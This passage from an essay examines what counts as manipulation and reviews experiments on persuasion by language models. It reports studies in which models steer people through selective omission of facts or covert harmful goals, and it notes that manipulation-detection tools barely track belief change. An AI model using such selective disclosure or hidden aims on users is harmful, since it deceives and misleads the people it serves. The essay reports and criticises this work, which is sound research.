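Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body raise a further difficulty, because they are not obviously manipulative even when smokers learn nothing new from them. A defender of the bypassing account might answer that fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer, so the pictures do appeal to reason in a broad sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the defender must then say which emotional appeals are reasonable, which is close to the question that "bypassing reason" was meant to settle.

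These cases refute any definition that equates cues with manipulation. They are weaker objections to the stronger version, in which a manipulator uses low elaboration to get a result that the arguments would not have produced. The forecaster's listeners would take an umbrella if they studied her data, and the smoking statistics support the pictures' message. Most listeners could not follow the data, so the test has to be what they would conclude if they could. That test depends mostly on how good the reasons are and only partly on the route.

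### One process or two?

Some psychologists doubt that there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people use both in the same way. Their example is Dr Smith, an environmental specialist who says that freon, a refrigerant, destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener already believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, so Smith's argument supplies the missing premise. Another has no view on ozone but believes that experts are right, so Smith's credentials supply the missing premise. Both listeners use the same if-then reasoning to reach their conclusion.

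Kruglanski and Thompson accept that evidence can be easy or hard to process, and that tired or indifferent people will use only the easy kind. But they deny that cues are in general easier to process than arguments, because an argument can be a single plain sentence and a speaker's record can be long and complicated. An experiment that compares a famous face with five product claims, as the razor study did, may therefore be comparing short evidence with long evidence. They report new experiments that fit this view, though they joke that "veritable mountains" of published findings seem to point the other way.

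The article drew fifteen commentaries, including one from Petty and colleagues, and Kruglanski and Thompson replied in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). Petty's main defence is that the routes differ in how people process information, not in what kind of information they process, since one feature can play several roles in the model. Petty and Briñol, in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, apply this to any feature of the source, message, recipient or context. Kruglanski and Thompson acknowledge that a feature can play several roles, but object that the model still gives cues and arguments different functions, while their unimodel gives both the same function. *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?*, a later comparison, supports Petty's position. It concludes that the unimodel explains nothing the older model cannot, and that two processes help explain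 when and how attitudes change.

The two-route model gives the bypassing account of manipulation little support, whether persuasion involves one process or two. If there is only one, manipulation cannot be defined as the use of a second. If there are two, Petty's defence implies that a speaker's expertise may work through either, so finding that it persuaded someone does not even show which route was involved.

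However, the unimodel doesn't make every cue a good reason. Kruglanski and Thompson count as evidence whatever a particular listener thinks is relevant. Someone who believes that badly dressed people are stupid will treat a shabby coat as evidence against the speaker. A theory of manipulation still needs some way to distinguish this listener from the forecaster's listener.

### Trickery, pressure and failing to respond to reasons

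Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals the manipulator thinks apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Iago, who gives Othello false suspicions and makes him jealous without cause, is the model case. On this view, graphic smoking warnings are not manipulative, because fear suits the danger. Anne Barnhill's version adds that the faults are typically not in the target's interest.

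This trickery account has trouble explaining manipulation that works by pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a terrible cook who tells his wife to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. He is manipulating her, but it is hard to find a false belief or unsuitable emotion that he is trying to produce. Anna's case is also a problem for Noggle. She wants Bob to hold a belief that she considers true and well supported, so by her own standards she is not making him fall short.

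Other philosophers treat manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. The pressure account covers nagging and emotional blackmail but not Iago's manipulation of Othello, and most of its defenders offer it as an account of only some manipulation. Kenton and colleagues dealt with this by joining bypassing, trickery and pressure with an "or". Klenk objects that such a list can inherit the false positives of each item on it, and that it doesn't explain what the items have in common.

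A third group still defines manipulation in terms of reasons but doesn't require it to bypass reasoning. Gorin suggested in 2018 that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target reasons perfectly well. This fits Green, who would have argued for other policies if the polls had been different. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason.

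It is hard to decide which reasons count. If they are the reasons that actually exist, and Anna is right about abortion, she may have helped Bob respond to them. If they are the reasons Bob himself would recognise, she made it harder for him to respond to them.

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators choose a method because it works, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. This definition does not require an intention to trick anyone, so it can cover a recommender system set up to hold people's attention. It may be too broad, since people dress up for job interviews because it works, and Klenk agrees that this does not look like manipulation.

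### Deception defined without a route

Deception is easier to define than manipulation, and computer scientists have a formal definition of it that does not depend on the route. *Defining deception in structural causal games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) uses causal graphs like those in the previous section, but with several decision-makers, so that one agent's choice can affect another's beliefs. Under its definition, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to believe something false. The definition is functional, meaning that it concerns how agents behave and does not require settling whether a machine has a mind like a person's.

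On this account, a speaker who knows the claim is false and discloses four of the ten findings to make the listener believe it is deceiving them, even though every statement was true and the listener thought hard about each one. Ward and colleagues therefore cover a case that a definition based on the routes misses. But deception is narrower than manipulation, and it does not cover the cook, who may mean exactly what he says, or Anna, if her view of abortion is correct.

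### The route as a warning sign

The best reply for the bypassing side is to use the route as evidence instead of as a definition. If an AI system keeps hurrying people or changing the subject when they ask for reasons, that is some evidence that its reasons are poor. This test will produce false alarms, because even an agent with fairly good arguments may gain when people think less, as in the earlier worked example.

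The route could also be one condition among several, as it already is in the stronger version of the bypassing account. Under that version, the forecaster is not manipulative, but the salesman who rushes a customer into a bad contract is. As a complete definition it would still miss Anna's case, so other criteria are needed. Klenk mentions that a list of criteria could be read as a family resemblance, in which no single item is enough to make something manipulation. That reduces the false alarms, but designers must still decide which kind of manipulation they are trying to prevent, since a disclaimer may deal with hidden influence and do nothing about pressure.

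Selective disclosure needs a separate check because it can work best on people who are thinking carefully, so looking for signs of careless thinking would not reveal it. An evaluator would have to compare what the system told the user with the relevant facts it had, and ask whether the user had any reason to expect a one-sided account.

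## What experiments show about how language models persuade

Selective disclosure takes some skill, because the speaker has to work out which facts would undermine the case. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game that tests this skill in people and in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

### Do arguments or cues carry the effect?

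In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them, and a persuader who reveals everything always loses. In one round, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring C. The target wants faster development, and it switches to A on learning that A would speed up development and that C would make AI less safe. But if the persuader also mentions the advantages of B, the target prefers B.

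In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always picked the proposal that best fitted its assigned values and the facts it had. Flattery and emotional appeals had no effect on it. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered no information. The persuader could see the bot's facts and values in "revealed" games but had to ask about them in "hidden" games. Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people, who either played a role with assigned values or followed their own. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

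| Target | o3, hidden | Human persuaders, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuaders, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance, which the researchers set at 10%. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders (4.7 per game against 6.1) and disclosed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5), a poor strategy when revealing one fact too many can lose the game. But when o3 could see what the bot knew and wanted, it won three times as often as people did. The bot responds only to relevant information, so these wins show that a language model can steer a perfectly attentive listener by choosing what to leave out.

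With human targets, o3 had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders only in the revealed games. The samples there were small, with 35 o3 games for assigned values and 18 for people's own values. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 asked about 0.4 questions per game and still won half the time.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have relied on rhetoric. They calculated that, after the same conversations, the bot would have sided with o3 in only 2% of the hidden games with assigned values, against 51% for people. But the experiment leaves open how much of o3's success with people came from cues. People's choices served their assigned values better than the bot's would have in 19% of games, and never served them worse. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its original choice, whereas people may have gone along with the persuader because they lost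 nothing by doing so. The instructions had also told them to listen to the other player.

Across a wider set of studies, language models were about as persuasive as people on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was a fiftieth of a standard deviation in the models' favour (g = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). About three quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, so the average may not apply in a particular setting. The search ended in May 2025 and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about newer models.

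Hölbling and colleagues interpret the pattern with the elaboration likelihood model. They suggest that language models may be more persuasive through the central route, because their messages are analytical, while people may be more persuasive through the peripheral route, because their messages are more emotional and personal. They infer this from the style of the messages, and the studies almost never measured how readers processed them.

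Language models and people do seem to differ in style. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, starting from questions that people had posted on Reddit. Most of the analysis covered conversations in which the models had no instruction to persuade. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies, compared with 22.6% of popular human comments on the same posts. People used more negative emotion and personal testimony. However, all but three of 7,657 model replies contained at least one "persuasive technique", which suggests that the categories include a lot of ordinary explanation. The users were also simulated, so the study cannot show that logic or any other technique changed anyone's mind.

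Hou's *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model* reports very different results. Two coders classified 11,942 comments from Chinese online platforms about AI-generated rumours, such as one that the Hanging Monastery had collapsed. They judged that 90.5% of the comments seemed to reflect the peripheral route. Three quarters of these expressed emotion without giving reasons, and many were angry demands to punish whoever had spread the rumour. The people making those demands presumably didn't believe the rumour, and they may have thought carefully before commenting. Several of the comments Hou quotes are about videos, so the study is weak evidence about persuasion by language models in particular.

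### Does persuasion by information stay truthful?

The largest experiment on this question is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. It involved 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, the factual richness of the replies mattered more than the size of the model or how much it tailored them to the person. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

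The first finding does not establish that models persuade by the central route. Statistics, whether real or invented, may convince someone who is thinking hard about them as evidence, or impress someone who is barely reading because there are so many.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (January 2026), Thomas Costello and colleagues tested whether models can also use their persuasive abilities to promote false beliefs. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards was about as good at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. This suggests that requiring accuracy could help limit manipulation, although such a rule would still allow selective disclosure.

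Developers can also train a model specifically to persuade. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 this way and showed its texts on ten political questions to American participants. They first trained the model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it refusing requests to be persuasive. Further training on examples of persuasive arguments then increased the attitude change its texts produced by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.30). A last stage, which trained the model to prefer arguments that had moved earlier readers more, added almost no further attitude change (d = 0.03).

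That last stage is close to the case that worries people who study incentives, since the model learns directly from how far each argument shifted its readers. Its failure here is only mildly reassuring, because the model was small (eight billion parameters) and the training pairs came from an existing set of arguments instead of the model's own attempts. GPT-4 succeeded in other studies but did no better than a neutral text in this experiment (d = −0.01), which suggests that the format was difficult for any model. The 835 participants read finished texts and could not reply.

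### Does the change last?

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes formed by the central route will last longer. The best-known evidence on lasting change from an AI conversation is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 experiment by Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later.

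This is what one would expect if people had thought the arguments through. But the experiment had no comparison group persuaded by cues, so the duration of the effect doesn't show that central processing occurred.

The same three researchers looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Just the Facts*, by varying the chatbot's instructions. The effect largely disappeared when the chatbot had to argue without facts and evidence, so politeness or the experience of being listened to is unlikely to explain it. It is still possible that some participants weighed the facts while others took the chatbot's fluent use of them as a sign of expertise.

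Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, emphasize this second possibility. They draw on Brown and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis of the original transcripts, which looked at how participants resisted. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." This is a complaint about the speaker, and Wardle and colleagues argue that other participants may have reacted the opposite way, deferring to a machine that seemed to know everything. If researchers never ask participants how they see the chatbot, they may attribute to its arguments an effect that came partly from its apparent authority.

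The transcripts give direct evidence only of resistance, so the claim about deference remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it fairly easily by asking people before the conversation how knowledgeable and impartial they expect the chatbot to be. If the facts are what persuade people, their quality should affect persuasion even among those who don't expect the chatbot to be knowledgeable or impartial.

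There is much less evidence on how long manipulation lasts. Moore and colleagues measured people's choices at the end of the game, and the three experiments on hidden aims discussed next measured beliefs or choices in the same session as the conversation. Longer studies face an ethical obstacle, because researchers who deceive participants normally explain the deception before letting them go, and the explanation may undo the effect they would need to track.

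### Does harm need manipulative tactics?

A system with a hidden aim might do harm through recognisable tricks such as guilt and false urgency, or by recommending the wrong thing in a helpful tone. If bad recommendations are enough to do harm without such tricks, looking for tricks will miss much of the harm.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed it with one of three versions of GPT-4o:

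- a neutral agent, which tried to help;
- a manipulative agent, which had a hidden instruction to steer them to a particular harmful option;
- a strategy-enhanced agent, which had the same instruction and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative agent and 41.5% with the strategy-enhanced one, compared with 12.8% with the neutral agent. In the financial scenarios, the rates for the two manipulative agents were again similar, at 61.4% and 59.6%. The neutral agent's financial rate is 28.3% in the paper's results and 35.8% in its abstract, both well below the other agents' rates.

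The experiment by Sabour and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. The prompt for the agent meant to lack such tactics still told it to consider the user's emotions and the vulnerabilities associated with their personality, and then to select a strategy. The prompt didn't list any strategies, but GPT-4o can use tactics such as flattery without a list. Each group also had only about 40 people making three decisions, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points between the two agents.

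The list may even have made people more suspicious of the agent. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the strategy-enhanced agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the plain one. Most people in both groups still called the agent helpful.

Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro is a better test because it was far larger and the researchers counted the tactics. Gemini 3 Pro is the newest model in any of these experiments with human participants. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They always gave the model a covert goal. In one condition they instructed it to use specific manipulative cues, and in the other, not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read cards with arguments for one side.

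The results on public policy offer the most useful comparison because that was the only area in which the researchers counted manipulative cues. These cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it had no such instructions. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other.

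Elsewhere the tactics sometimes seemed to help. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions more often strengthened a view that people already held, though it was no better at reversing one. In health, it reversed more views than the other version, which did worse than the cards on one measure. So how much manipulative instructions help depends on the subject.

Results also varied by cue. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt showed less change in the direction the model was promoting, while those in which it disparaged other groups showed more. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so this result doesn't show that guilt backfires.

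*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday requests for advice, such as whether to start investing. GPT-4o talked to 1,035 people, sometimes with a hidden incentive that was either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it. When the incentive was harmful, people had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale, but that figure counts movement in both directions and includes conversations with no hidden incentive, so it does not measure manipulation.

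Every agent with a hidden incentive in this study also received manipulative tactics to use, so the study can show that the combination affects people, but not whether the incentive alone would have been enough.

The three experiments show that an AI system can lead people to worse choices with few obvious tricks, but none of them tests how much of its success depends on hiding its aim. To test this, some participants would need to talk to an agent that pushes the same option and admits it, for example by saying that the shop earns more from this product. If disclosure removed most of the effect, that would support the view that covertness is central to manipulation.

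### Reading the route from the text

Measuring belief change is much easier than finding out how it happened. Many researchers study the text of the message, because software can score thousands of conversations cheaply.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, offer one of the more careful tools. It scores English text on 15 dimensions, which they base partly on the elaboration likelihood model. "Evidence" and "logic" are among those meant to correspond to the central route, and "authority" and "scarcity" are among the peripheral ones. The software counts features such as numbers, named sources and words like "therefore". For most features the score is

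1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 words or so of text. Two matches give a score of 0.63 and eight give 0.98. A made-up statistic counts for as much as a real one.

Gong and colleagues state that their scores do not establish whether a claim is true or an argument valid. They also note that the number of premises can work as a peripheral cue, even though the index counts premises as appeals to reason. Omissions are another problem, because a text that cites four favourable findings looks well supported even if its author left out six unfavourable ones.

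Tools that look for manipulation are also a poor guide to how much a conversation changes people's beliefs. Shen and colleagues ran prompts from four published frameworks on their conversations and compared the resulting scores with how far people's beliefs had moved. Eight of the nine scores had correlations within 0.05 of zero, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. GPT-4o did better when they asked it to predict the person's final belief from the conversation and their starting belief, with a correlation of 0.46 between predicted and actual change. The tools may still be good at finding manipulative language, which is what their designers built them to do.

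To learn whether a conversation persuaded people by the central or the peripheral route, researchers would have to vary both the strength of the model's arguments and how much people have at stake, as in the razor experiment. None of the experiments on people described here did this. One difficulty is that a chatbot adapts to each person's replies, so an argument that was weak in the pretest may not stay weak. Researchers could fix the arguments in advance, but then they would be studying something more like a leaflet than a conversation.
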